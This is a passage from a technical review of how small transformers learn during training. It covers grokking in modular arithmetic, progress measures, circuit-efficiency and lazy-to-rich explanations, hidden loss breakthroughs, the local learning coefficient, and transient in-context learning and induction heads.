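Grokking differs from the plateaus described so far because the model has already fitted its fixed training set, and only the loss on unseen examples stays high.

Power, Burda and colleagues first described the effect in *Grokking* (2022). They trained two-layer transformers on half of the table for an operation such as division modulo 97 and tested them on the other half. Training accuracy was nearly perfect within 1,000 steps. Test accuracy hardly improved until about step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to catch up.

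Smaller training sets lengthen the delay. Power and colleagues trained models to combine permutations of five objects, using 25–30% of the table. In this range, removing one percentage point of data raised the median time to generalise by 40–50%, but the models took no longer to fit the training data.

### Addition as rotation

Nanda and colleagues analysed a one-layer transformer that they had trained to add two numbers modulo 113. Its input was the two numbers, a and b, followed by an equals sign. Each training step used the whole training set, which was 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. They also used weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights.

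The model treats numbers as angles on a circle, so that adding b means rotating by b. It does this at several frequencies k, with wₖ = 2πk/113:

1. The embedding turns a and b into the sines and cosines of wₖa and wₖb.
2. The attention heads and the MLP combine them with identities such as cos(wₖ(a + b)) = cos(wₖa)cos(wₖb) − sin(wₖa)sin(wₖb).
3. The output weights give each candidate answer c a score proportional to cos(wₖ(a + b − c)) and add up the scores for all frequencies.

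For the correct answer, every cosine equals 1. A single frequency barely separates the correct answer from some wrong ones. At k = 14, for example, an answer off by 8 still scores 0.998. The model used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the correct answer would score 5 and the answer off by 8 would score only 1.4.

These cosines explain 95% of the variance in the model's logits. Removing any of the five *key frequencies* raised the loss significantly, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. Models trained with four other seeds learned the same algorithm with different frequencies.

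### Restricted and excluded loss

Nanda and colleagues used the algorithm to define two progress measures. Both start by splitting the logits into waves of different frequencies.

- **Restricted loss** is the loss after deleting everything except a constant and the waves in a + b at the key frequencies. It is low when the generalising circuit works on its own.
- **Excluded loss** is the loss on the training data after deleting only the key frequencies. It is low when the model can answer its training examples from memory.

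The two measures divide training into three phases:

| Phase | Steps | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Flat, near zero | Flat, high | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Near zero | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

During circuit formation, the model relies less and less on having memorised its training examples, but this change isn't visible in either the training loss or the test loss. The sum of the squared weights falls in this phase and then drops sharply during cleanup, as the weights used for memorising are removed.

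A simple calculation shows why the test loss has to wait for cleanup. On a training example, both circuits favour the correct answer, so their scores add up. On an unseen example, suppose the memorising circuit favours a wrong answer instead. If all other answers score 0, the losses are:

| Strength of generalising and memorising circuits | 6 and 10 | 8 and 8 | 10 and 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
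| Test loss | 4.0 | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| Restricted loss | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.005 |
| Excluded loss | 0.005 | 0.04 | 0.25 |

In the first column, the generalising circuit would do well by itself, but the memorising circuit outweighs it on unseen examples. This simple calculation wrongly implies that the test loss would fall well before cleanup, since it gives a loss of 16 for strengths of 0 and 16. The measured test loss stayed flat. The restricted loss also kept falling during cleanup, so the real circuit was still improving.

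Memorisation ended at around step 1,400 for all five seeds, but the later phases came at different times, so the end of memorisation doesn't predict when the test loss will fall. Both measures also depend on the frequencies that the finished model uses. Nanda and colleagues suggest computing the excluded loss for each of the 56 possible frequencies and taking the largest value. With this method, researchers don't need to know in advance which frequencies a run will use, but they still need to know that the model uses frequencies.

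### Circuit efficiency

If both circuits fit the training data, something must make the model replace one with the other. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023), Varma, Shah and colleagues argue that the generalising circuit is more efficient, meaning that it produces larger logits from weights of the same total size. Larger logits lower the cross-entropy loss even at 100% training accuracy, while weight decay favours smaller weights. Shifting weight to the more efficient circuit helps reduce both the loss and the weight penalty.

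A memorising circuit needs more weight for every example it stores, but a generalising circuit doesn't, so there should be a critical dataset size above which generalising is more efficient. For the test loss to fall long after the training loss, the generalising circuit must also be slower to learn. Varma and colleagues simulated two competing lookup tables and found no delay when both were equally fast to learn. When the generalising table was less efficient, the test loss never fell.

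They then tested the theory on one-layer transformers that add modulo 113:

- **Efficiency.** Models trained on random labels, which they could only memorise, needed larger weights for the same logits as the dataset grew. For models that relied on the generalising circuit, dataset size made no difference.
- **Ungrokking.** The researchers trained a model on the full table and then continued on a small part of it. Below a certain size, test accuracy fell from 100% to nearly zero. As predicted, this threshold did not depend on the strength of weight decay.
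- **Semi-grokking.** Near the critical size, a model may end up with a mixture of both circuits. Of 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 training examples, at least 6 ended with a late rise to only partial test accuracy, such as 83%.

Ungrokking is the most convincing result, because the model already had a working circuit and was not trained on any new examples that could have overwritten it. Semi-grokking is weaker evidence, because the theory allowed it but did not require it. The theory also does not explain why the generalising circuit is slower to learn.

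### From fixed features to learned features

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) propose in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* that test loss falls late because training starts out *lazy* and only later becomes *rich*. In lazy training, a network hardly changes its internal features and fits the data with those its random starting weights provide. In rich training, it learns new features, which in grokking are the ones that generalise. Kumar and colleagues expect a delay if the initial features suit the task badly and the dataset is large enough to generalise from, but not so large that training and test loss fall together.

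This account predicts no delay in a network that learns features from the start. According to *Position* (2025), Kumar and colleagues confirmed this in several settings. Smaller starting weights, a scaled-down output or larger target values can move a network out of the lazy regime. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) had already linked grokking to the overall size of the weights. They produced it on image, language and molecule tasks and eliminated it on algorithmic tasks.

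However, grokking doesn't always require feature learning. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) observed it in linear regression, which has no features to learn. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) reports that weight size has been widely observed to correlate with grokking, but that the causal relationship is unclear. Varma and colleagues accept that large starting weights can delay generalisation, but expect something else to cause the delay in algorithmic tasks.

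The two accounts are compatible, because the efficiency account is about which solution the network ends up with and the lazy training account is about why it gets there late. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) analyses a similar combination, in which a network quickly fits the data with its initial features and then drifts slowly towards a solution with smaller weights and learned features.

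### Representation and readout

*Two Speeds of Learning* separates a network's final layer, the *readout*, from the *representation* that the earlier layers produce. On modular addition, sparse parity and combining permutations, the representation improved gradually from early in training, which challenges the idea that features stay fixed at first. The readout adapted faster and fitted the training examples before the representation was good enough to generalise.

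The researchers trained a new linear readout on the same training examples to judge the representation separately from the model's own readout. If the new readout does better on unseen examples, the representation supports better answers than the model gives. Restricted loss is similar because it also removes part of the output to test how well the rest performs.

The same analysis casts doubt on an example from Liu and colleagues, in which a network appeared to grok handwritten digits. *Two Speeds of Learning* attributes the delay to an unusual training set-up that made the representation worse early on, so results from that example may not apply to modular arithmetic. The two-speed account describes the delay more accurately than a sudden switch from lazy to rich training does, but it doesn't explain why the representation takes so long to develop.

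### Splits that prevent grokking

*Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues, 2026) describes the delay geometrically, using two regions of weight space, one where training loss is low and one where test loss is low. A model groks if it enters the first region quickly and reaches the overlap much later. This is partly true by definition, because any model that has only memorised its data is in the first region but not the second. The account becomes testable when it predicts how changing the data will move the regions.

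Tian and colleagues trained a transformer to add modulo 97, using half of the 9,409 pairs. With a random split, it grokked. They then kept each pair (a, b) together with its mirror image (b, a), so both were in the training set or both in the test set. With a training set of the same size, test accuracy stayed low in ten runs with different seeds and splits. Grokking gradually returned as the researchers reduced the share of mirrored pairs kept together from 100% towards 70%. In a random split, the share is about 50%.

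Mirrored pairs have the same sum, so the new split gives the model less information. A random half of the table includes about 75% of all pairs in at least one order, while the new split includes only 50%. Varma and colleagues' theory could explain this if the model can memorise both orders as one fact. The experiment therefore shows that the number of examples is a poor measure of dataset size, but it doesn't establish that geometry is the cause.

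A small rise in a progress measure does not guarantee that the test loss will later fall. The models that failed to generalise still developed some stronger frequencies, though less clearly than a model that grokked.

### Rounding errors

Tian and colleagues also list numerical stability among the proposed explanations and credit it to Prieto and colleagues (2025). Rounding can plausibly stall training after memorisation. If the correct answer scores 22 points higher than each of the other 112 answers, the exact loss is about 0.00000003. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can round this to zero and lose much of the remaining gradient.

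Nanda and colleagues found that rounding error from computing the loss at lower precision could cause *slingshots*, sudden spikes in the loss during training. But many of their one-layer models grokked without slingshots. If rounding error contributes to the delay before the test loss falls, it should matter most without weight decay, because the logits can then keep growing.

### Whether weight decay is necessary

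Weight decay isn't necessary for grokking, because Power and colleagues did not use it in the run where test accuracy lagged by almost a million steps. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their theory incomplete. They suggest that gradient descent itself may weakly favour efficient circuits, and that weight decay speeds up the shift to them.

Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking without regularisation. The excluded loss did not rise either, so the generalising circuit apparently never formed. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, also led to grokking in all three seeds when it switched off 20% or 50% of the neurons. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights did not lead to grokking.

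Hampton, Khan and Khan (2026), in *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking*, replaced weight decay with fixed lengths for the residual stream vectors, the output weights or both. They counted a run as successful if test accuracy exceeded 95% within 50,000 steps.

| Fixed length | Weight decay | Successful runs | Average step of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 2 of 10 | 44,100 |
| Residual stream | Yes | 10 of 10 | 4,500 |
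| Residual stream | No | 0 of 20 | – |
| Output weights | No | 0 of 10 | – |
| Both | No | 10 of 10 | 1,240 |

The two settings with fixed output weights also multiplied the logits by 10, and the one that failed had a head start from embeddings that already contained waves. A likely explanation is that fixing both lengths limits the size of the logits, so the model can't keep lowering its loss by becoming more confident in the same memorised answers. If only one length is fixed, the other can still grow. Hampton and colleagues caution that their experiments do not separate the effect of output size from that of forcing the vectors onto a sphere.

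The run in the first row was also much slower than that of Nanda and colleagues, which used a higher learning rate. The results show that weight decay can be replaced, but the size of the speed-up may be different in other set-ups.

### Multiplication modulo 113

In earlier studies, models trained on modular multiplication seemed to use all frequencies, with no clear structure. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, traced this to the order in which researchers had arranged the numbers. Modulo 113, every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3, and multiplying two powers means adding their exponents. For example, 17 is 3⁵ and 9 is 3². Their product, 153, leaves a remainder of 40, which is 3⁷.

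When Nguyen sorted the numbers by exponent, four key frequencies appeared. In this order, 496 of the 512 MLP neurons each responded mainly to a single frequency, while none did in the usual order. The model had learned the same kind of rotation as the addition model, but applied it to the exponents. A restricted loss based on the usual order would not have detected the circuit.

The model memorised its training data by about step 500, and the test loss fell between steps 9,000 and 14,000. This timing is close to that of the cleanup phase for addition, but it is not independent evidence. As Power and colleagues had pointed out, the tokens carry no numerical meaning, so multiplying non-zero numbers modulo 113 is the same task for the model as adding modulo 112. Nguyen analysed only the finished model, so the experiment does not show when the circuit began to form.

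### Whether grokked circuits transfer

In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a task that requires a model to combine two facts. For example, if Ada works for Acme and Acme is based in Oslo, the model should be able to say where Ada's employer is based. The transformer used the same weights in several layers, so it could look up the second fact with the weights that found the first. It learned 40,000 individual facts, but 2,000 of them never appeared in a combined question during training.

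The researchers decoded the hidden states between layers to see whether the model had found the linking entity (Acme in this example). The model fitted its training data after about 100,000 steps. Over the next 200,000 steps, it began to find the linking entity in test questions that used the 2,000 held-back facts. Its final answers to these questions became stable only after 1,000,000 steps, so the first half of the computation formed long before the second half worked reliably.

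However, the model already used the same route for facts that had appeared in combined questions. When He and colleagues added training questions that used each held-back fact in both positions, the model learned to answer the test questions by this route within 300,000 steps. In this task, the late rise in accuracy seems to happen when the remaining facts become usable in an existing circuit.

Test accuracy can even rise late without that circuit. When the added questions used the held-back facts only in second position, test accuracy again rose late, but the linking entity did not appear between the layers. The decoding method could have missed it if the model stored it in an unusual form. But these models were also bad at using new facts, which supports the conclusion that they worked differently.

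To test transfer, He and colleagues taught the grokked model 2,000 new facts. If a new fact came first in a combined question, the model often found the linking entity and could answer immediately. If the new fact came second, the model found the linking entity but failed to answer without either another long period of training or many more examples. At least in this architecture, the circuit had not become a general procedure for combining any two facts.

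### What carries over to online training

Nanda and colleagues compared fixed and fresh data on three other tasks: adding five-digit numbers, continuing a repeated sequence and picking out one special token. With fresh examples at every step, training and test loss dropped sharply together on each task. With only 700 examples for addition or 512 for the other tasks, the models grokked. Limited data therefore creates the gap between training and test loss, but the loss can drop suddenly even with fresh data.

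Interdependent parts can grow slowly in both settings. Varma and colleagues built this into their simulation by making each circuit's strength the product of two trainable numbers. The slow growth could help explain why generalising circuits take longer to form than memorised answers, although they assumed this difference in speed rather than deriving it.

The cleanup phase does not occur in the same form in online training. Because the data is always fresh, the model has no memorised answers to remove, and any circuit that improves its predictions on unseen examples also lowers the training loss. An older partial solution may still interfere with a new circuit, but the older solution also has to work on new data. A delay of thousands of steps between the circuit working and the loss falling is therefore much less likely, and weight decay isn't needed to end it.

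## Internal changes that the loss curve hides or exaggerates

A loss curve shows the average loss over every token in a batch at each step. That average can fall smoothly while a model learns individual skills abruptly, and it can stay nearly flat while attention heads change their function. Accuracy curves, by contrast, can make a gradual improvement look like a jump.

### Many sharp drops in one smooth curve

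Suppose a model learns 1,000 equally important skills in 10,000 steps. Each skill takes 200 steps to learn and starts at a random time. In any stretch of 200 steps, the model finishes about 20 skills, give or take 4 or 5. The average loss therefore falls at a nearly steady rate, even though the loss on each skill plateaus and then drops. If there were only one skill, the entire fall would happen within 200 steps, or 2% of training.

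In 2023, Michaud and colleagues proposed the quantisation model to explain the smooth loss curves of language models. As Barez and colleagues describe it, this explanation treats capabilities as discrete units that a language model may learn abruptly. The units occur at different frequencies in the data, so the language model learns them at different times.

Suppose the k-th most common skill accounts for a share of the loss proportional to 1/k², and the model learns each skill after training on the same number of examples of it. If it learns the first skill at step 100, it learns the k-th at step 100k².

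| Skill | Step at which the model learns it | Share of the starting loss it removes | Share of the loss left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 100 | 61% | 39% |
| 10th | 10,000 | 0.6% | 5.8% |
| 100th | 1,000,000 | 0.006% | 0.6% |

Only the first few drops would be visible. After that, the loss roughly halves each time the number of steps quadruples, which looks like smooth progress. Even in the parity task, which has just 16 rows to learn, each drop in the average loss is small.

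In *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), researchers discouraged BERT from developing attention patterns that follow sentence structure. Its validation loss declined gradually, but its ability to predict short phrases improved in separate jumps, starting with the phrases that need the longest context. In ordinary training, the jumps seemed to happen together, but this may be because they came later, when the saved checkpoints were further apart.

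### Splitting the loss by token and by direction

Plotting the loss for each kind of token can reveal changes that the overall loss curve hides, if the researcher knows which kinds to separate. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) instead groups tokens whose losses change at similar times, without naming any skill in advance.

A token may depend on several skills, so they also split each token's loss by direction in weight space. For a small training step, the change in the loss is approximately

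Σ ⟨b, gradient⟩ · ⟨b, change in the weights⟩

Each term in the sum is the part of the change in loss due to movement along one of a set of perpendicular directions b. If movement along one direction lowers a token's loss by 0.03 and movement along another raises it by 0.03, the token's loss stays flat even though both parts change. The method, called POLCA, also corrects for curvature and sums each part over training.

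Kangaslahti and colleagues tested it on a three-layer transformer that added three-digit numbers. Every 200 training steps, they added a direction in which the loss curved most strongly. They then dropped the directions along which the average loss had risen by the end of training. Finally, they clustered 5,000 output tokens by the shape of their loss curves and checked whether any cluster consisted of digits that require a carry.

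| Curves used for clustering | Highest share of carries in any cluster | Clusters with a "hidden breakthrough" |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of each token | 51% | 0% |
| Change in the loss of each token | 52% | 0% |
| Loss change due to individual weights | 79% | 2% |
| Loss change along POLCA directions | 97% | 36% |

The tokens' ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions but not the carries. The 97% figure is partly due to selection, since a method that produces more clusters has more chances of producing a pure one. But one of the first two directions already gave a cluster that was 90% carries, so selection probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

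The last column is weaker evidence. Kangaslahti and colleagues count a breakthrough as hidden if the point of greatest acceleration in the curve falls, on average, after step 1,000, when the overall loss has levelled off. Even a curve that bends gently has such a point, so the criterion identifies late changes without testing whether they are sharp.

In a three-layer language model trained on Wikipedia, 22 of the 26 directions kept had at least one cluster with a simple grammatical description. One cluster, for example, contained cases where the next word was "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Sometimes the model improved on one kind of noun phrase while getting worse, by a smaller amount, on another. These changes would partly cancel in the average loss.

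Researchers can use this method to find which tokens and which stretch of training to examine, but a breakthrough along a direction doesn't show when a particular circuit formed. A direction can combine several concepts, as Kangaslahti and colleagues acknowledge, and a cluster of carries doesn't identify the heads that compute them.

### Accuracy metrics that create jumps

Exact-match accuracy counts an answer as correct only if every token is correct. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets a 16-token answer right with probability p¹⁶.

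| Probability of each correct token | Loss per token in nats | Exact-match accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.00002 |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 0.003 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.44 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.85 |

If a model raises p, the probability it gives each correct token, from 0.5 to 0.7, it removes almost half of its loss, but its exact-match accuracy on a 16-token answer is still practically zero. Exact-match accuracy also makes a model seem to learn tasks with longer answers later, even if every token improves at the same speed. Accuracy passes 50% when p reaches 0.84 for a 4-token answer, but only when p reaches 0.96 for a 16-token answer.

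Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo used this argument in 2023 against reports that large language models acquire some abilities abruptly as they get larger. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025), most of the jumps became smooth trends when they replaced all-or-nothing scores with continuous metrics. Schaeffer and colleagues allowed that some real discontinuities might exist.

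Small transformers provide the clearest evidence that sudden drops are not just an effect of accuracy thresholds, because their cross-entropy loss also drops. In Singh and colleagues' image-labelling model, it fell from ln 2 to nearly zero. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* shows how such a drop can arise. It reduces the Markov-chain model to two numbers, one for previous-token attention and one for matching, and sets the output weights to their best values for each pair. The loss is then flat while both numbers are near zero, drops steeply where both are about 1, and is flat again at higher values.

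Schaeffer and colleagues wrote about differences between models of different sizes, whereas these drops occur within one training run. A sudden drop in cross-entropy shows that the predictions improved quickly, which rules out an artefact of accuracy scoring. It does not show whether any single part of the model changed quickly.

A metric chosen to reveal hidden changes can also exaggerate them. Hong and Hong trained a small character-level transformer on Shakespeare and report a transition that the loss curve doesn't show. They regard their measures, which include the number of correctly spelled words, as continuous and free of arbitrary cutoffs. But a five-letter word is correct only if all five characters are. If each character is independently right with probability 0.7, the whole word is right 17% of the time, and raising that probability to 0.9 raises the figure to 59%. At least part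 of their transition could therefore come from counting whole words.

### Step axes and thresholds

Researchers often plot training steps on a logarithmic axis, which gives steps 10 to 100 as much room as steps 10,000 to 100,000. This can create an apparent plateau. For example, a loss that decays exponentially as e^(−t/1,000) is steepest at the start and has no plateau. Its values at steps 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 are 0.999, 0.99, 0.90, 0.37 and 0.00005. A logarithmic axis spaces these points evenly, so the curve looks flat at first and then drops.

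The same logarithmic axis makes late drops look more sudden. A drop that lasts 2,000 steps takes up almost half the distance between two powers of ten if it starts at step 1,000, but less than 1% if it starts at step 100,000. Plotting the same run on a linear axis reveals both effects. Hong and Hong use a linear axis for this reason, although it doesn't solve the problem with counting words.

An emergence time does not show the shape of the curve. A loss that falls in a straight line to zero over 10,000 steps and one that drops all at once at step 5,000 both reach half their starting value at step 5,000. Recording when each loss has fallen by 10% and by 90% would distinguish them. The steady curve reaches these thresholds at steps 1,000 and 9,000, while the sudden one reaches both at step 5,000.

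### The local learning coefficient

A model's internal structure can also change without a noticeable drop in any of these curves. One way to look for such changes is to measure how many small adjustments to the weights leave the loss almost unchanged, usually with the *local learning coefficient*, λ. This coefficient comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which different weights can produce the same function.

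For weights at a local minimum of the loss, V(ε) is the volume of nearby weights whose loss is at most ε higher. As ε shrinks, V(ε) shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, apart from a logarithmic factor. When the coefficient λ is low, the volume shrinks slowly, so many changes to the weights barely raise the loss.

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives exact examples of the local learning coefficient. A weight w that raises the loss by w² contributes ½ to the coefficient, one that raises it by w⁴ contributes ¼, and an unused weight contributes nothing. The coefficient is therefore roughly half the number of weights the model effectively uses. It doesn't measure curvature, since 100w² contributes the same ½ as w².

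Computing the volume directly is impossible for a transformer, so researchers estimate λ with a random walk that starts at the current weights w*. Each step follows the gradient of the loss, adds noise and pulls the weights back towards w*. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ · (average loss during the walk − loss at w*)

nβ sets how strongly the walk is biased towards low loss. If most directions are flat, the walk can move far without raising the loss much, and the estimate is low. For a single weight with loss w², and without the pull, the walk settles into a distribution proportional to e^(−nβw²). The average of w² is then 1/(2nβ), so the formula gives the correct estimate of ½.

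The theory also gives a reason to expect stages. In Bayesian inference with n examples, the favoured region of weights is approximately the one with the lowest value of

n · loss + λ ln n

Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.50 and λ = 10, and a more complex one has a loss of 0.49 and λ = 50. Bayesian inference favors the simple solution until n reaches about 42,600, when the difference in loss begins to outweigh the difference in complexity. Hoogland and colleagues use this as an analogy for training, because gradient descent isn't Bayesian inference.

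### Stages in two small transformers

Hoogland and colleagues estimated the coefficient throughout the training of two models. One was a two-layer, attention-only language model with about 3 million weights. The other had about 50,000 weights and learned linear regression from examples in its input. They placed a stage boundary wherever the coefficient briefly stopped changing, then looked for changes in each model's predictions and attention heads.

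| Stage | Steps | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| Language 1 | 0–900 | Predicts the next token from the current one |
| Language 2 | 900–6,500 | Uses positions and learns common sequences of three or four tokens |
| Language 3 | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads begin to form |
| Language 4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form and in-context learning improves |
| Language 5 | After 17,000 | No significant change found |
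| Regression 1 | 0–1,000 | Learns to predict about zero, whatever the examples |
| Regression 2 | 1,000–40,000 | Learns to use the examples |
| Regression 3 and 4 | 40,000–126,000 and 126,000–320,000 | Gets worse on unusually large inputs, and many normalisation weights fall to zero |
| Regression 5 | After 320,000 | No significant change found |

The loss curve clearly shows the first two stage boundaries in the regression run, but not the boundary between stages 3 and 4 or those in the language run. In regression stages 3 and 4, the model kept improving on typical inputs but became less reliable on large ones. A test loss computed on typical inputs would not show this decline.

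The coefficient fell during both of these stages, probably in part because the output came to depend on only a few entries of the residual stream. It also fell in the third language stage, even though the model was building part of its induction circuit. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that interaction between heads may be responsible. Saddle-to-saddle theory doesn't predict such simplification, since the models it describes become more complex with each step.

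### Whether the coefficient dates circuits

The local learning coefficient λ is defined only at a local minimum of the loss, so it doesn't formally apply at the saddle points behind the plateaus that need explaining. In the two-weight model with loss ½(1 − ab)², the solutions form the curve ab = 1, and λ = ½ there because the loss rises only when the weights move off the curve. The plateau is caused by the saddle point at a = b = 0, where λ is undefined because some nearby weights have a lower loss. If the random walk used to estimate λ finds those weights, the estimate could be negative.

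Hoogland and colleagues admit that most of their checkpoints aren't minima. They got stable estimates by pulling the walk back toward the checkpoint strongly enough, but they say why this works is an open problem. The settings also need tuning, and settings that work at the end of training can fail earlier.

The stage boundaries drawn from these estimates also depend on the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, the cutoff below which a slope counts as zero, and whether the slope is measured per step or against ln t. For example, a coefficient that rises steadily by 1 every 10,000 steps has a slope against ln t of 0.1 at step 1,000 and 10 at step 100,000, so the same cutoff could easily place step 1,000 in a plateau but not step 100,000.

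Two checks suggest that the stages are more than an artefact of these choices. Across five seeds, the first four language stages and all five regression stages appeared every time, though the last language stage split further in three runs. A simpler, curvature-based measure of the regression model's loss landscape revealed only one of the four stage boundaries.

The stage boundaries match the formation of circuits less closely. Hoogland and colleagues measured attention to the previous token and to earlier copies of the current one, two standard tests that don't use the coefficient. Attention to earlier copies rose in stage 4, as expected if each circuit forms within a single stage. But previous-token attention rose slightly in stage 2 and kept growing through stages 3 and 4. The heads that later formed the induction circuit also began to read from and write to the same part of the residual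 stream in stage 2, before induction appeared in the model's attention or predictions. A boundary therefore marks a broad change in the model and can fall while a circuit is still forming.

The researchers also searched for changes after placing the boundaries, and a model changes in so many ways during training that some changes are likely to fall within any given stage. Barez and colleagues note that nobody has yet used the coefficient to predict a transition before it happened. According to them, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined individual parts more closely by varying one head's weights at a time. Heads of the same type had similar curves, and the method revealed a previously unknown circuit for common token sequences with gaps. But it takes a lot of compute, since even the whole-model estimates for the small language model took about 200 GPU hours.

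### In-context learning that fades

A model can lose a capability while its loss keeps falling. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a 12-layer transformer to label an image after seeing eight labelled examples. Three of the eight always belonged to the same class as the image to be labelled, and each class kept the same label throughout training. The model could therefore copy the label from the sequence (in-context learning) or memorise the label for each class.

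The training loss can't distinguish these strategies, so the researchers used two tests. In the first, they relabelled the classes 0 or 1 at random, which made memorised labels useless. In the second, they removed all examples of the final image's class, so only memorised labels could help. Accuracy on the first test rose, but the gain later disappeared. Accuracy on the second increased slowly, and the training loss kept falling throughout.

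An earlier study with the same settings stopped at 500,000 steps, before in-context learning peaked, so readers could have concluded that it lasts. Singh and colleagues trained for up to 50 million steps. Extra layers had no consistent effect on the decline. More classes slowed the decline, as did a moderately uneven mix of common and rare classes, but a very uneven mix prevented in-context learning from appearing. Penalising large weights seemed to stop the decline. Such a penalty also favours the more general solution in grokking, although in that case the general solution appears last.

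*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) explains a similar shift as a changing trade-off between loss and complexity, with complexity measured by the local learning coefficient. This resembles the calculation with 42,600 examples, where a slightly more accurate but more complex solution replaces a simple one. This kind of trade-off can explain why a solution fades, but it doesn't identify which parts of the model change.

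### Strategies that share a layer

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, traced those parts in a two-layer, attention-only transformer. Each input contained two labelled images and then a third from one of the same two classes, out of 12,800 classes in total.

Their results revise the earlier account, in which memory simply replaced in-context learning. The final model had memorised which label belongs to each class, but it could use this information only if the label appeared in the sequence. It chose the correct label 98.7% of the time even when that label was next to the wrong image, but did hardly better than chance when the label was absent. To compare the two strategies directly, the researchers swapped the two labels in the sequence. The model first followed the swapped labels and later returned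 to the memorised ones, and the two strategies coexisted between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences.

Both strategies use the same second layer, which finds a label and copies it, but they differ in the first layer. During in-context learning, the first layer's heads attend to the previous token, as in an induction circuit. Later, each position attends to itself. To confirm this, the researchers inserted the final second layer into earlier checkpoints. Checkpoints from the first drop onwards behaved almost as they had before the swap. When the researchers instead inserted one checkpoint's embeddings and first layer into all later checkpoints, those checkpoints behaved much like the one that supplied the weights.

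The second layer of the final strategy therefore formed during the loss drop that produced the earlier strategy. A researcher who dated the final strategy by when its behaviour appeared would date half of its circuit much too late.

The strategies also help each other form. On data with random labels, where only in-context learning works, the model stayed on a long plateau. It learned quickly when the researchers supplied the second layer from the finished model. That layer might have helped only because it had already been used for in-context learning, so they also tried second layers from a model trained only on data that reward memorised labels. Layers saved after about 10 million to 32 million training sequences still worked, but earlier and later ones did not.

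When the researchers continued training that same model on the ordinary data, the two strategies competed. In-context learning emerged and faded as usual when training resumed from early checkpoints, but it never emerged from late ones because the first layer had already specialized in the other strategy.

Singh and colleagues reproduce this pattern with four vectors, a, b, c and d:

L = (E₁ + μ) · E₂ + α‖a‖²‖d‖²

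The product of a, b and c represents in-context learning, and E₁ is its squared error. The product of d, b and c represents the second strategy, and E₂ is its squared error. The shared vectors b and c represent the second layer. The loss multiplies the two errors, so improving either strategy lowers it. The last term penalises having both a and d, so they compete. In the simulation, d has eight times as many entries as a and learns more slowly, so a grows first. With μ above zero, only the second strategy can bring the loss to zero, so a later shrinks back to zero.

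If μ is zero, the faster strategy should last. The researchers tried to create this condition by using exactly the same image for the example and the final item, which makes in-context matching easier. In-context learning then persisted in the small transformer and showed no sign of decline in a 12-layer one. This supports the mathematical model, though in-context learning in the 12-layer transformer could still have declined later.

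### Sharp drops from gradual parts

The loss can drop sharply even when no part of the circuit changes suddenly, as the three-number model of an induction circuit showed. Barez and colleagues attribute the drop in the image-labelling model to the largely additive effect of many gradually developing heads. But a sum of gradual curves is itself gradual, so the steepness more likely comes from the parts of the circuit multiplying each other, as the clamping experiments indicate.

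The calculation for exact-match accuracy also applies inside the model. Suppose a circuit has four parts in a row, each passing on a fraction p of the signal, and p rises steadily from 0 to 1 over 10,000 steps. The output is p⁴, and the loss is ½(1 − p⁴)².

| Step | Strength of each part | Output | Loss, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 98% |
| 6,000 | 0.6 | 0.13 | 76% |
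| 9,000 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 12% |

No part of this circuit grows faster over time, yet the loss hardly changes in the first 3,000 steps, and most of its decrease comes between steps 6,000 and 9,000. A researcher could therefore correctly report steady growth from measuring the parts, or a plateau and a drop from measuring the loss.

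## Whether language models show the same pattern

The loss of a language model usually falls smoothly. In 2022, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* reported an exception, a small bump early in training that coincides with the formation of induction heads. Researchers later ran many experiments on small transformers to explain this event.

### The induction bump

The study followed 34 transformers through training, from attention-only models with one layer to full-scale language models. In models with more than one layer, three things happened between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens:

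- Induction heads formed. To detect them, the researchers repeated a random sequence of tokens and measured how much each head attended to the token after the earlier copy of the current one.
- The model got better at using earlier text. At first, its loss on the 500th token of a text was less than 0.15 nats below its loss on the 50th. Afterwards the gap was about 0.4 nats, which means that the correct token typically got 1.5 times the probability at the later position. The gap then stayed at that level for the rest of training and was similar for all model sizes.
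- The overall loss fell more steeply for a short while, then slowed down again.

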